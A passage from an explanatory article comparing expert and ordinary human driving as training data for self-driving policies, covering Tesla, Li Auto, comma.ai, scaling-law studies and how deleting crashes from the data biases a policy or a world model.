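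Some clips showed owners taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing. These takeovers provide data on how to recover from the system's own errors. A team in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians, and managers restricted access to the footage. So Tesla keeps footage of at least some near misses. It is unclear from the labellers' accounts whether Tesla trains on this footage as examples to copy or to avoid, or uses it only to test new software.

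Five of the labellers said that FSD clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers treated as a low priority. The software may have learned to speed from owners, but Tesla also offers an aggressive setting called "Mad Max", so the company may have intended the speeding. In either case, a review team can't remove the speeding if its managers have decided to tolerate it.

Reuters also found evidence against Tesla's claim that fleet data make local preparation unnecessary. Before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, staff filmed the service area for months, and labellers marked the area's lights, signs and other features. The Utah labelling office doubled to about 300 people and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said Tesla had trained the cars for particular manoeuvres on particular streets.

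The interviews show how Tesla used its data, but not how often FSD fails. Labellers saw only the clips assigned to them, which overrepresented problems. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer the news agency's detailed questions.

Tesla's safety statistics are not a reliable check either. For much of 2025, Tesla executives claimed that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. They had compared Tesla crashes that set off an airbag with national crashes that needed a tow truck, which are often milder. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared airbag crashes in both groups for Reuters and found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between such crashes. Two other researchers checked his calculation. This does not mean FSD is three times safer, because Tesla compares fairly new cars with much older ones, and owners use FSD mostly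 on highways.

Elluswamy made a more modest claim in 2026, that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla by hand with its active safety features on. This avoids comparing new cars with old ones. But owners can still switch FSD off where they expect trouble, and a human supervises it while it drives. Neither figure measures the policy by itself, or how much of its performance comes from training on ordinary drivers.

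### Li Auto's 3% standard

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto chose its drivers far more strictly. In a 2024 interview, translated in KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Li Auto's head of driving research, Lang Xianpeng, says that only 3% of the company's 800,000 owners met its standard for a high-quality driver. That is still 24,000 people, who would produce almost five times the planned size of L2D every day if each drove for an hour.

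Li Auto's staff based the standard on their subjective evaluations of how the cars drove. It excluded people, however skilled, who often accelerated or braked sharply, steered suddenly or set off automatic emergency braking. Lang's reason was "garbage in, garbage out". Recordings of the drivers who met the standard, together with good recordings from earlier projects, gave the company millions of clips.

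As described, this driver filter selects smooth drivers rather than just removing dangerous ones. Most drivers in the 100-Car study were low-risk, so a cut at 3% rejects many safe people too. The filter may favour easy routes, because someone who commutes through dense traffic has to brake hard more often than someone on empty roads. It also leaves the policy with fewer examples of sudden but necessary manoeuvres.

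The two companies' clip counts are not comparable. Lang describes a clip as several seconds of driving, while Tesla's clips lasted up to a minute. A million five-second clips would total about 1,400 hours, roughly a tenth of the driving in a million Tesla clips.

Li Auto added other training data and safeguards because its 24,000 carefully chosen drivers were evidently not enough to teach the system everything. When any driver took over from the system, the car sent the company a recording, and a world model generated similar scenes as tests. If the company had no similar recordings ready for training, it searched its database for some. A new version had to fix the original error and pass a wider set of tests before release. The company also kept some handwritten rules against extreme actions, such as turning the steering wheel 180 degrees, and added a second model trained on traffic regulations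 and driving-test material.

Li Auto has since moved beyond imitation. In March 2025, the industry site Gasgoo reported on its new driving model, MindVLA, which improves through reinforcement learning in a simulated world. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions and training strengthens those that score well. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, from July 2025, attributes the change to the limits of imitation and describes a mix of synthetic data and simulation. *WorldRFT*, a paper Lang co-wrote with Yang, Lu and colleagues, also fine-tunes a planner through reinforcement learning.

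This has not made fleet data less important to the company. In Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (December 2025), Lang still calls large-scale real-world data the decisive factor, ahead of model design. Li Auto does not appear to have said whether the 3% standard still applies. No one outside the company has published a check of the standard, or a comparison between a policy trained on the 3% and one trained on all drivers.

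### comma.ai and Wayve

The American company comma.ai sells a small device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that Sonmez and colleagues list among the systems trained by imitation. According to its documentation, openpilot uploads users' drives by default and comma.ai trains its models on them, though users can turn this off. These drivers are ordinary car owners, but people willing to fit such a device are hardly typical. Openpilot was also steering during parts of their drives, so the company has to separate human driving from its own software's. Comma.ai does not appear to publish a standard of driving skill like Li Auto's.

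There is too little public information to place the British developer Wayve on either side of the dispute. Its 2023 paper on GAIA-1, a world model that generates driving video, describes 4,700 hours of driving recorded in London between 2019 and 2023 but does not identify the drivers. Wayve did not sell cars, so the recordings presumably came from test vehicles or partners' fleets, not private owners.

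### Imitating surrounding vehicles

A developer without customers can still learn from ordinary drivers, because every recording car films the traffic around it. While an expert waits at a red light, another car may be turning left and a third giving way to a cyclist. In 2022, Chen and Krähenbühl proposed training a policy on the paths of all the vehicles a car observes. Sonmez and colleagues select only some of these paths, using nuPlan, a public dataset of 1,282 hours of driving from four cities.

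The researchers first remove vehicles that leave the view, go more than 50 metres away or are off the road, such as cars parked in driveways. They then add up how much each remaining vehicle changes direction. They choose a vehicle with probability proportional to *e*^(*h*/τ), where *h* is this total and τ is a constant, so a small τ strongly favours cars that turn or change lanes. The software then recalculates the scene from the chosen vehicle's position and treats its path as another expert demonstration.

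The test used 280 difficult scenes in a closed-loop simulator where other traffic replayed its recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, safety margins, comfort and progress:

| Training scenarios | PLUTO alone | Best version with surrounding vehicles | Worst version with surrounding vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.60 | 65.73 | 49.57 |
| 10,000 | 61.95 | 72.54 | 66.70 |
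| 100,000 | 74.81 | 77.38 | 75.37 |

With 10,000 scenarios or more, every version beat PLUTO alone. The best version with 10,000 scenarios came within about 2 points of PLUTO alone with 100,000, and its collision score was slightly better, 92.45 against 91.23. This is good evidence that ordinary drivers' paths can partly replace additional expert recordings.

With 1,000 scenarios, two of the four versions did worse than PLUTO alone, although Sonmez and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Choosing vehicles uniformly at random was the worst option at that size and the best at 10,000. The results include no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The gain at 100,000 scenarios was under 3 points, much smaller than at 10,000, which suggests that borrowed paths help most when a developer has little data of its own.

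The method also yields less information about these drivers than a carmaker has about its customers. The recording car can estimate another vehicle's path, but not how its driver used the pedals or what the driver could see. A driver who brakes for a child hidden from the recording car would seem to brake for no reason.

Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vehicles they copy may be driving unsafely, and suggest that future work classify drivers and filter out the bad ones. Their selection rule may increase this risk because it favours large changes of direction, which come from swerving and abrupt lane changes as well as careful turns at junctions. A passing car is in view for only a few seconds, so a developer could grade the clip but would not have the driving history needed to apply a standard like Li Auto's.

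## Skill against volume: what the experiments show

Yaak, Tesla and Li Auto do not appear to have published a direct comparison between policies trained on skilled drivers and policies trained on ordinary ones. Researchers have mostly run related experiments that varied the skill of people operating a robot arm, the habits of a programmed driver, the quality of the sensors or the hours of training data.

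### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

The closest of these experiments on human skill comes from robotics. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people operate simulated robot arms by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The team trained policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations and on combinations of them. It also used 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator. In the task below, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The figures show how often the trained policy succeeded:

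| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

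With equal numbers of demonstrations, skill made a large difference. Training on 100 demonstrations from experienced operators even worked better than training on 200 from the other four people.

Adding weaker demonstrations to good ones hurt one kind of policy and helped the other. When the team added the inexperienced operators' 100 demonstrations to the experienced operators' 100, plain behaviour cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%. The policy with memory, which also uses recent moments, rose from 66.0% to 73.3%, perhaps because recent movements helped it distinguish between the two kinds of operator. Whether a developer should drop weaker drivers therefore depends partly on the network that will learn from them.

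The difference also depends on the task. When the arm only had to move a drinks can, the policy with memory succeeded 92.0% of the time when trained on data from inexperienced operators and 99.3% when the operators were experienced.

Each group had only two people, so some of the differences may come from the individuals in them. The single experienced operator was probably both more skilled and more consistent than a group of six. Beginners with a remote control also fumble far more than most people who have driven for ten years, so the gap between expert and ordinary drivers is probably smaller than the gap between these operators.

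### What makes a demonstration easy to learn from

Skill is only part of what makes a demonstration useful. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines a good dataset as one that trains a policy to stay in the situations the expert would visit. Two properties determine this. *Action divergence* is the gap between what the policy does and what the expert would do in the same situation. *Transition diversity* is the variety in what happens after the same action, for example because the road is wet or the wind gusts.

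If a task takes *H* decisions, and *d*ₜ is the average action divergence at decision *t* in the situations that the policy reaches, then

distribution shift ≤ (1/*H*) × Σ (*H* − *t*) *d*ₜ, summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

Early errors weigh more because they have longer to push the policy off course. In a one-minute drive with 600 decisions, an error in the first counts 600 times as much as one in the last. If the divergence is the same value *d* at every decision, the bound is *d*(*H* + 1)/2, or about 300*d*. A robot operator who finishes in half the time roughly halves the bound. A driver who halves the journey time by speeding does too, so a low bound does not mean the driving is good.

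Belkhale and colleagues tested the two properties by adding random noise to a scripted demonstrator. In some datasets the noise disturbed the robot's movement, and in others it changed the demonstrator's actions. They compared the two kinds of noise at levels that produced the same range of situations. With few demonstrations, noisy actions harmed performance much more, because the policy could not learn the intended action from a handful of inconsistent examples. Disturbing the robot's movement helped up to a point, as it did when Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the steering of a car.

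When disturbances are too large, a small dataset covers the possible situations too sparsely. In the paper's formula for a situation described by two numbers, if the disturbances double in size, a developer needs about four times as many recordings to keep the same chance that one of them resembles a given situation.

This suggests that a self-driving car learns better from data that covers many situations but shows similar responses to each one. Recording many ordinary drivers increases the variety of both situations and responses. Deliberately placing a few experts in difficult situations would also provide varied situations, but with more consistent responses.

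Turning this theory into a score for choosing drivers is hard. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much operators' actions varied in similar situations in Mandlekar and colleagues' robot data. On the nut task, inexperienced and experienced operators scored almost the same (0.061 and 0.062), but policies trained on the inexperienced operators' data succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the experienced operators' data. The inexperienced operators had grasped the nut in different places, a difference in strategy that the moment-by-moment measure did not capture. The length of the demonstrations was a better guide, at 350 decisions for the inexperienced operators and 190 for the experienced ones.

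### When the expert sees more than the learner

Two equally skilled experts can teach a policy very differently. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues trained a network on recordings of PDM-Lite, a program that drives in the CARLA simulator (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024). PDM-Lite has exact information about all other road users, while the network has only a camera and a laser scanner.

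By default, the program slows down when a pedestrian is about to step into its path, even if a parked vehicle still hides them. The team changed its settings so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. The program hit pedestrians no more often than before, but the network trained on its driving hit them about a quarter as often, probably because the reason for braking was now visible to the network.

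At night, the network still sometimes failed to brake for a pedestrian who appeared in the headlights at the last moment. The expert would have braked earlier, so the recordings contained no example of braking that late.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the same program more systematically. The restricted version ignores road users and traffic lights outside the network's camera view. It slows down in darkness and heavy rain, and leaves extra room for oncoming cars at junctions instead of relying on their exact speeds.

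The team then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each version of the program. It tested both resulting networks on 36 routes of about 2 km, scoring them from 0 to 100 on the share of the route completed, with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Training on the restricted expert's data raised the network's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on these routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The restricted expert itself scored 73 on the longer routes, the same as the original, so better driving by the expert does not explain the gain.

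The program also had the full route, while the network received only the next target point and often steered straight for it, ignoring hazards. Two changes that didn't require a better driver raised the network's score on the longer routes. Changing how it processed the target point raised the score from 34.1 to 40.7, and adding the previous and following points raised it to 42.1.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to human drivers. A person can't see through a parked van, so recordings of people avoid the most extreme mismatch. But people use information that a car's cameras don't capture, such as the sound of a siren or knowledge of which corner children cross when school ends. An instructor who has worked in one town for years may slow down at that corner before any child appears, and the recording would show braking without a visible cause. An ordinary driver who brakes on seeing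 a child might be easier to copy, though less safe.

Neither study tested human drivers, and Nguyen and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach applies to human demonstrations. A developer could still check whether the recording shows the reason for each manoeuvre. Smoothness would be a poor substitute, because a standard like Li Auto's would probably have rejected the sharper braking that made Zimmerlin and colleagues' network safer.

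### Ten times more data from cheaper sensors

Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021), in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?*, found that data from lower-grade sensors worked better than data from high-grade sensors when there was ten times as much of it. The result is about sensor quality, so it isn't evidence for training on ordinary drivers.

The Lyft researchers started with 1,000 hours of recordings from the company's autonomous vehicles in the Palo Alto area. Their planner used a map showing the positions of other road users, not raw images. To imitate cheaper sensors, they deleted road users more than 20, 40 or 60 metres away, or outside a field of view of 70, 130 or 270 degrees. They then tested every planner with full-quality input.

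Training on 100 hours of data with a 40-metre range and a 270-degree view gave better results than training on 10 hours of full-quality data. For several combinations of range and view, 1,000 hours of degraded data also beat 100 full-quality hours. When the team finished the training with 100 hours of full-quality data, the planner performed almost as well as one trained on 1,000 full-quality hours.

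The degraded recordings still contained the same human driving. Most of the road users that affected the planner's decisions were within 40 metres, so removing distant ones did little harm. Bad driving is a different kind of fault, because it changes the action that the network learns to copy. More recordings can average out such faults only where they differ from driver to driver, not where most drivers share them.

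Chen and colleagues' result therefore supports one part of the case for fleet data, that customers' cars don't need expensive sensors. But they only simulated the cheap sensors, and real ones could fail in ways the simulated ones didn't.

### Dropping and weighting recordings

Many recorded frames add almost nothing to training. Zimmerlin and colleagues filtered a dataset of expert driving to remove repetition rather than bad driving. They kept every frame in which the expert's target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second or its planned direction by more than half a degree, plus a random 14% of the remaining frames. This left 51% of the dataset, so they trained for twice as many passes to keep the number of updates similar. The network scored 5.6 on CARLA's official test routes, compared with 5.2 for the full dataset. The difference is small, but halving the data evidently did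 no serious harm.

Rarity alone is a poor guide to which moments matter. A widely used method gives rare target speeds more weight in training and common ones less. When the team removed this weighting, the network's score on shorter test routes rose from 82 to 85. The most common target speed was zero, which covers emergency stops for pedestrians as well as long waits at red lights, so the method gave both less weight.

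In *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Lee, Oh and colleagues tried to weight recordings by quality. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the situations in a small set of recordings known to come from an expert. Such a network makes larger errors on unfamiliar situations, so they used the size of its error to give every other recording a weight between 0 and 1. The policy then practised driving and earned a reward for reaching situations like those in highly weighted recordings.

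They tested this in a racing simulator with 1,200 labelled expert moments and 48,000 unlabelled ones. Half of the unlabelled moments came from the expert, which was itself a trained network, and half from a half-trained network. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Use of the data | Score |
|---|---|
| All recordings treated as expert | 0.56 |
| Only the labelled expert recordings | 0.77 |
| Unlabelled recordings weighted by quality | 0.87 |
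| All unlabelled recordings treated as bad | 0.89 |

Treating everything as expert driving was clearly the worst choice. But estimating the quality of each recording was no better than assuming that all the unlabelled ones were bad, even though half were good. Weighting had a clear advantage with 600 labelled moments, 0.80 against 0.59, but with only 100 the weights were so unreliable that the score fell to 0.06.

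In a second test, a person drove a model car around a track to provide the expert runs. The weighted method scored 0.79, and the method that treated all the runs as expert scored 0.68. The bad driving again came from half-trained networks, so neither test shows whether the method can recognise a careless human driver.

The method has a more serious problem for road driving, because it treats unfamiliar situations as bad ones. A recording of a car sliding towards a barrier looks nothing like an expert's normal driving, however well the driver recovers, so it would probably get a low weight. The policy would then lose recovery data it needs.

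Knowing which recordings ended in failure doesn't solve the problem either. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Plain behaviour cloning, which copied both, succeeded 64.0% of the time. Two reinforcement-learning methods that used the outcomes succeeded only 44.7% and 6.0% of the time, while the best method tested reached 75.3%.

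### How much each extra hour adds

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of training on larger and larger amounts of data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured one at NVIDIA with ten datasets, each twice as large as the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their network predicted the car's path from a camera image. They measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went, and fitted this curve:

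error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The errors are scaled so that the largest, from the smallest dataset, is 1. The first number is a floor that more data can't reduce, and each doubling of the hours removes about 24% of the error above it. At 8,192 hours the curve gives 0.58, so even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by less than 7%. The team calculated how many additional hours smaller improvements would need:

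| Reduction in error | Additional hours |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

Even these figures may be too low. A curve fitted to the datasets up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error level that actually took 8,192.

The floor is partly due to the network's size, since a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's result at 8,192. The kind of driving matters too. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, so most of each additional hour was more lane keeping.

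Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did a similar study with Li Auto. Their datasets ranged from 10,000 demonstrations to 4 million (about 30,000 hours). The prediction error was proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so each doubling reduced it by about 12%. This curve has no lower limit above zero, but the error might stop falling beyond the amounts of data tested.

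The team also changed the mix of demonstrations while keeping the total at 2 million. Doubling the examples of two rare manoeuvres that the policy handled badly reduced the error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

This took only several hundred or several thousand extra examples. According to the general curve, a 12% improvement in the average error would take another 2 million demonstrations. The two figures measure different things, but the second improvement requires far more data. This suggests that a large fleet is useful mainly for finding particular situations, and much less for adding hours of ordinary driving.

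Waymo used far more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's professional safety drivers, more than 220 years of full-time work for one person. The company left out all driving by software to keep the quality high. A company with enough money can therefore collect a great deal of data from trained drivers.

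The Waymo models predict the movements of the car and nearby road users from processed scene information. Their error fell as a power law of the computing used for training. For the best results, the model should grow faster than the dataset. With ten times the computing, the model should be about 4.3 times larger, but the dataset less than three times larger.

For the same amount of computing, however, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needs much more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because rare driving situations take a lot of data to learn.

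### Whether the gains appear in closed-loop tests

The closed-loop results are less consistent. Naumann and colleagues let their policies drive in two simulated highway scenarios and measured how far each went before leaving the drivable area. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although prediction error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither using larger networks nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator's helped. The researchers attribute this partly to distribution shift.

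The result is weak evidence about stronger systems. The network was deliberately simple and had no information about past moments, and a policy that leaves the road every kilometre is far from usable. The simulator's images also differ from real ones.

Zheng and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in 100 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Route following and progress improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The scenes did not fully match those in the prediction tests, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

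At Waymo, by contrast, closed-loop results improved as prediction error fell. The company increased model size, data and computing together, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. In Sonmez and colleagues' study, PLUTO's closed-loop score also rose as the training set grew. More data can therefore improve actual driving, but a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving.

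Mandlekar and colleagues had a similar problem with robots. When they chose the policy version that best predicted held-out demonstrations, or the last version, it succeeded 10% to 100% less often than the best version they trained.

A policy trained on ordinary drivers may predict other ordinary drivers very well because it has learned their bad habits. If the test recordings come from experts, the expert-trained policy has an advantage simply because it has learned their style. Only a closed-loop test would show which policy drives more safely.

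### Experts against ordinary drivers at equal hours

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on skilled human drivers with one trained on the same number of hours from ordinary drivers. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison.

The robot results are the best available reason to expect that data from skilled drivers will train a better self-driving car than the same number of hours from ordinary drivers. The size of this advantage on the road is unknown, and it may be small once a developer has removed the worst drivers from the data.

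Developers choose between a little expert driving and much more ordinary driving. A sensible compromise would be to train first on a large, filtered fleet dataset and finish with expert driving. Chen and colleagues used this order successfully with cheap and expensive sensors, but they did not test it with drivers of different skill.

A better experiment would collect, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours from instructors and from ordinary owners in the same cars and on the same routes. Researchers would train the same network several times on each dataset, test every policy in closed loop, and work out how many ordinary hours match one expert hour. They would need to do this separately for routine driving and emergencies, because expert data may be better for one and worse for the other. L2D could supply the instructors' data, but it has no recordings of ordinary owners.

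## What removing crashes and bad drivers does to the data

Recordings of driving instructors and ordinary owners will both include some bad driving and a few crashes. Deleting the bad driving and crashes can make a cloned policy a little safer, but it also removes the evidence a world model needs to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

### Why developers discard crashes

The loss in behaviour cloning doesn't depend on how a drive ended. If a driver looking at a phone runs into a stopped van, the policy learns from the seconds before the crash as it does from any others, so it learns to keep going. Few other drivers get that close to a stopped van at speed, so the data may contain no other example to copy. The seconds after the impact aren't useful either, because the driver no longer controls the car.

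There is some evidence that policies inherit failures in this way. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cloned a policy from about 300,000 moments of automatic driving in the CARLA simulator. The automatic drivers succeeded on 95.45% of their routes, and the policy on 95.3%. The close match may be a coincidence, because the policy was tested in a different town. In a simpler car-following task, the recordings also included some crashes, but the cloned policy never crashed in testing, so a few crashes in the training data don't always make a policy crash.

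Many researchers remove crashes and bad drivers from their training data. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Decision Module by Imitating Driver's Control Behaviors*, had people drive in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. They rejected any drive with a collision, a dangerous move or a broken traffic rule, and kept 100 of the 1,000 drives they collected for each scenario. A single policy trained on the kept drives from four scenarios still collided in 2% to 14% of its trials in those scenarios, and in 6% and 18% of trials in two new ones.

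Zhu and Zhao (2022), in *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections*, were stricter. They recorded people driving through simulated junctions with 20 to 30 pedestrians, and stored only the successful drives with good control, more than 800 in all. A drive failed if the car hit something, strayed out of its lane for too long, took too long to arrive or finished at a poor angle. The team's own network collided in 0% to 2.5% of test drives, while two older networks collided in 1.6% to 18.8%. So a policy can drive fairly safely without training on crashes, but its safety depends heavily on the network. Neither team trained a policy on the unfiltered drives, so we can't tell whether the filtering helped.

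Both teams also added random disturbances while people drove, so that the recordings would include corrections. Suppose the disturbances cause 100 skids and the drivers recover from 70. Once the filter removes the 30 that end in crashes, every skid left in the data ends in a recovery, so skidding looks harmless.

### How an outcome filter changes the actions

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of dropping every recording that ends in a crash. Let *p*(*a*|*s*) be the share of drivers who take action *a* in situation *s*, and let *c*(*s*,*a*) be the probability that this action leads to a crash. The filter keeps a recording of that action with probability 1 − *c*(*s*,*a*). Among the remaining recordings, the share of drivers taking the action is

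*p*(*a*|*s*, no crash) = *p*(*a*|*s*) × (1 − *c*(*s*,*a*)) / (1 − *c̄*(*s*))

Here *c̄*(*s*) is the average crash probability of all the drivers in that situation. Dividing by 1 − *c̄*(*s*) makes the shares add up to 1 again. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalizes this formula to recordings selected by any score, not just by whether they ended in a crash.

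When crashes are rare, the filter hardly changes what the policy copies. Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 encounters with a slower car ahead. In 20% of them the driver follows closely, with a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, and in 80% the driver keeps back, with a risk of 1 in 100,000:

| Action | Encounters | Crashes | Encounters kept | True risk | Estimated risk after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
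| Follow closely | 200,000 | 200 | 199,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Keep back | 800,000 | 8 | 799,992 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |

Deleting the 208 crashes reduces the share of close following from 20% to 19.98%. A policy that reproduces these shares would have about 207.8 crashes per million encounters instead of 208. Almost every driver who followed too closely did not crash, so the bad habit remains in the data. To remove it, a developer would have to drop the recordings of close following, including those without a crash.

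An outcome filter has a larger effect in emergencies, where crashes are common. Suppose 1,000 drivers suddenly find a car stopped across their lane. Half brake, and 40% of those crash. The other half swerve, and 80% of those crash. The filter keeps 300 recordings of braking and 100 of swerving, so the share of braking rises from 50% to 75%. A policy that copied all the drivers would crash 60% of the time, while one that copied only the drivers who didn't crash would crash 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80%, or 50% of the time.

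The improvement is no accident. If a policy reproduces the recorded shares of each action, the filter lowers its crash rate in a given situation by

variance of *c* among the recorded actions / (1 − *c̄*)

In the emergency, the variance is 0.04 and 1 − *c̄* is 0.4, which gives the 10-point improvement. Because a variance can't be negative, the filter never raises the policy's crash rate in this ideal case. This is the best argument for deleting crashes, but it assumes plenty of recordings and a policy whose inputs include everything that affected the outcome.

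Even then, the policy swerves a quarter of the time, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gambling game. A player picks each of three actions equally often. The safe action always pays 1, while one of the two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If we keep only the rounds that paid exactly 1, the player took the safe action in two thirds of them and that gamble in the other third. A policy cloned from these rounds loses 0.17 per round on average, while always taking the safe action would earn 1 per round.

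The filter also leaves fewer emergencies to learn from. In the example, it deletes 600 of the 1,000 emergency recordings, but almost none of the routine driving. Emergencies already contributed very little to the training loss, and now they contribute 60% less.

### How the danger disappears from the record

The filter does much more damage to a model that predicts outcomes. In the car-following example, the estimated crash risk becomes zero for both actions, although close following is really 100 times as dangerous. Suppose that following closely saves time worth 1 unit and that a crash costs 10,000. The expected values are:

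| Action | With all recordings | After deleting crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 1 − 10,000/1,000 = −9 | 1 |
| Keep back | 0 − 10,000/100,000 = −0.1 | 0 |

A planner that chooses the action with the higher value keeps its distance when it uses all million recordings, but follows closely after 208 of them are deleted. The same deletion hardly affected the cloned policy.

If a complete record of 200,000 encounters contains no crashes, the true risk of a crash per encounter is unlikely to be above about 3 in 200,000. A record with the crashes removed gives no such limit, because it would contain none however high the risk was.

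A world model also learns what other road users are likely to do, and the filter distorts this too. If *s*′ is the next situation and *c*(*s*′) is the probability of a crash from there, then

*p*(*s*′|*s*,*a*, no crash) = *p*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) × (1 − *c*(*s*′)) / (1 − *c*(*s*,*a*))

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1% of the close-following encounters, and 10% of those hard-braking encounters end in a crash, which accounts for all 200 crashes. Deleting the crashes leaves hard braking in 1,800 of 199,800 encounters, or 0.90%. A model trained on the remaining recordings slightly underestimates how often the car ahead brakes hard and learns that a close follower always stops in time.

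Reinforcement learning theorists describe the same bias in general terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if we assume success and then infer how the world behaves, the inferred events skew towards favourable ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a policy derived this way acts as if it had more control over events than it has, and may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

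Villaflor and colleagues' car-following task shows how this can happen on the road. A car follows another along a straight line for ten seconds, earning points for distance and losing 100 for a crash. Half the time, the car ahead brakes hard at the last possible moment. Otherwise it speeds up, and the follower can't predict which will happen. The team trained a network to choose actions that aim for a given score. When they set this target to the best score in the recordings, the network crashed every time the car ahead braked. The best scores came from drives in which the car ahead had sped up, so the network drove as if that car always would.

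Aiming for the best score is a much stricter selection than dropping crashes. With a lower target, the network never crashed, but it scored only 68.9, compared with 78.6 for the best of the recorded drivers. The team's own method learned the policy separately from a model of the other traffic and chose the plan with the best worst-case outcome. It scored 78.5 without crashing, but it needed a traffic model that predicted both braking and speeding up. If the closest followers had crashed whenever the car ahead braked, deleting the crashes would have removed every example of that braking from their recordings.

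In a harder CARLA test, the network aiming for the best score had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for the cloned policy, although results varied widely between training runs. Selecting by outcome can therefore improve a policy even when it makes the policy too optimistic.

Crashes can be missing from driving data even if nobody deletes them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the people who record the data, including safety operators, resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so the dangerous moments that are recorded almost always end safely. The paper calls this survivorship bias and reports that two existing world models predicted only 9% and 12% of real crashes half a second beforehand.

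### Judging the driving instead of the outcome

A filter can avoid much of this bias if it selects clips by what the driver did rather than by the outcome. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained to reproduce a chosen result will do so reliably only if the result contains no information about chance events. Avoiding a crash depends partly on luck, so it fails this condition, but braking can meet it because it is the driver's choice.

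In the emergency with the stopped car, a developer could keep every recording of braking, including the 200 that ended in a crash, and drop every recording of swerving:

| Filter | Recordings kept | Share that brake | Policy's crash rate | Apparent risk of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Outcome filter | 400 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Clip filter that keeps braking | 500 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

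The clip filter produces a safer policy than the outcome filter, and the recordings it keeps still show the true risk of braking. However, they no longer contain any information about swerving, so a world model trained on them would have to extrapolate to predict what happens when a car swerves. This is a smaller problem than learning that swerving is safe, because a developer can check which actions the data cover.

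The developer also needs evidence that braking is the better choice, and in this example it comes from the crashes. Someone therefore has to study the crashes before deciding which recordings the policy should copy.

Reviewers usually watch a clip to the end. If they see a crash, they are likely to judge the driver more harshly than if the same manoeuvre had worked, so filtering clips by their grades partly filters them by outcome. One remedy would be to have reviewers grade clips that stop just after the driver acts. They could also grade a random sample of full clips to measure how much seeing the ending changes their marks.

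### What a driver filter removes

If a driver filter keeps the crashes of the drivers it selects, it doesn't make their driving look safer than it was. Its main drawback is that the data will include few emergencies, because careful drivers seldom get into them.

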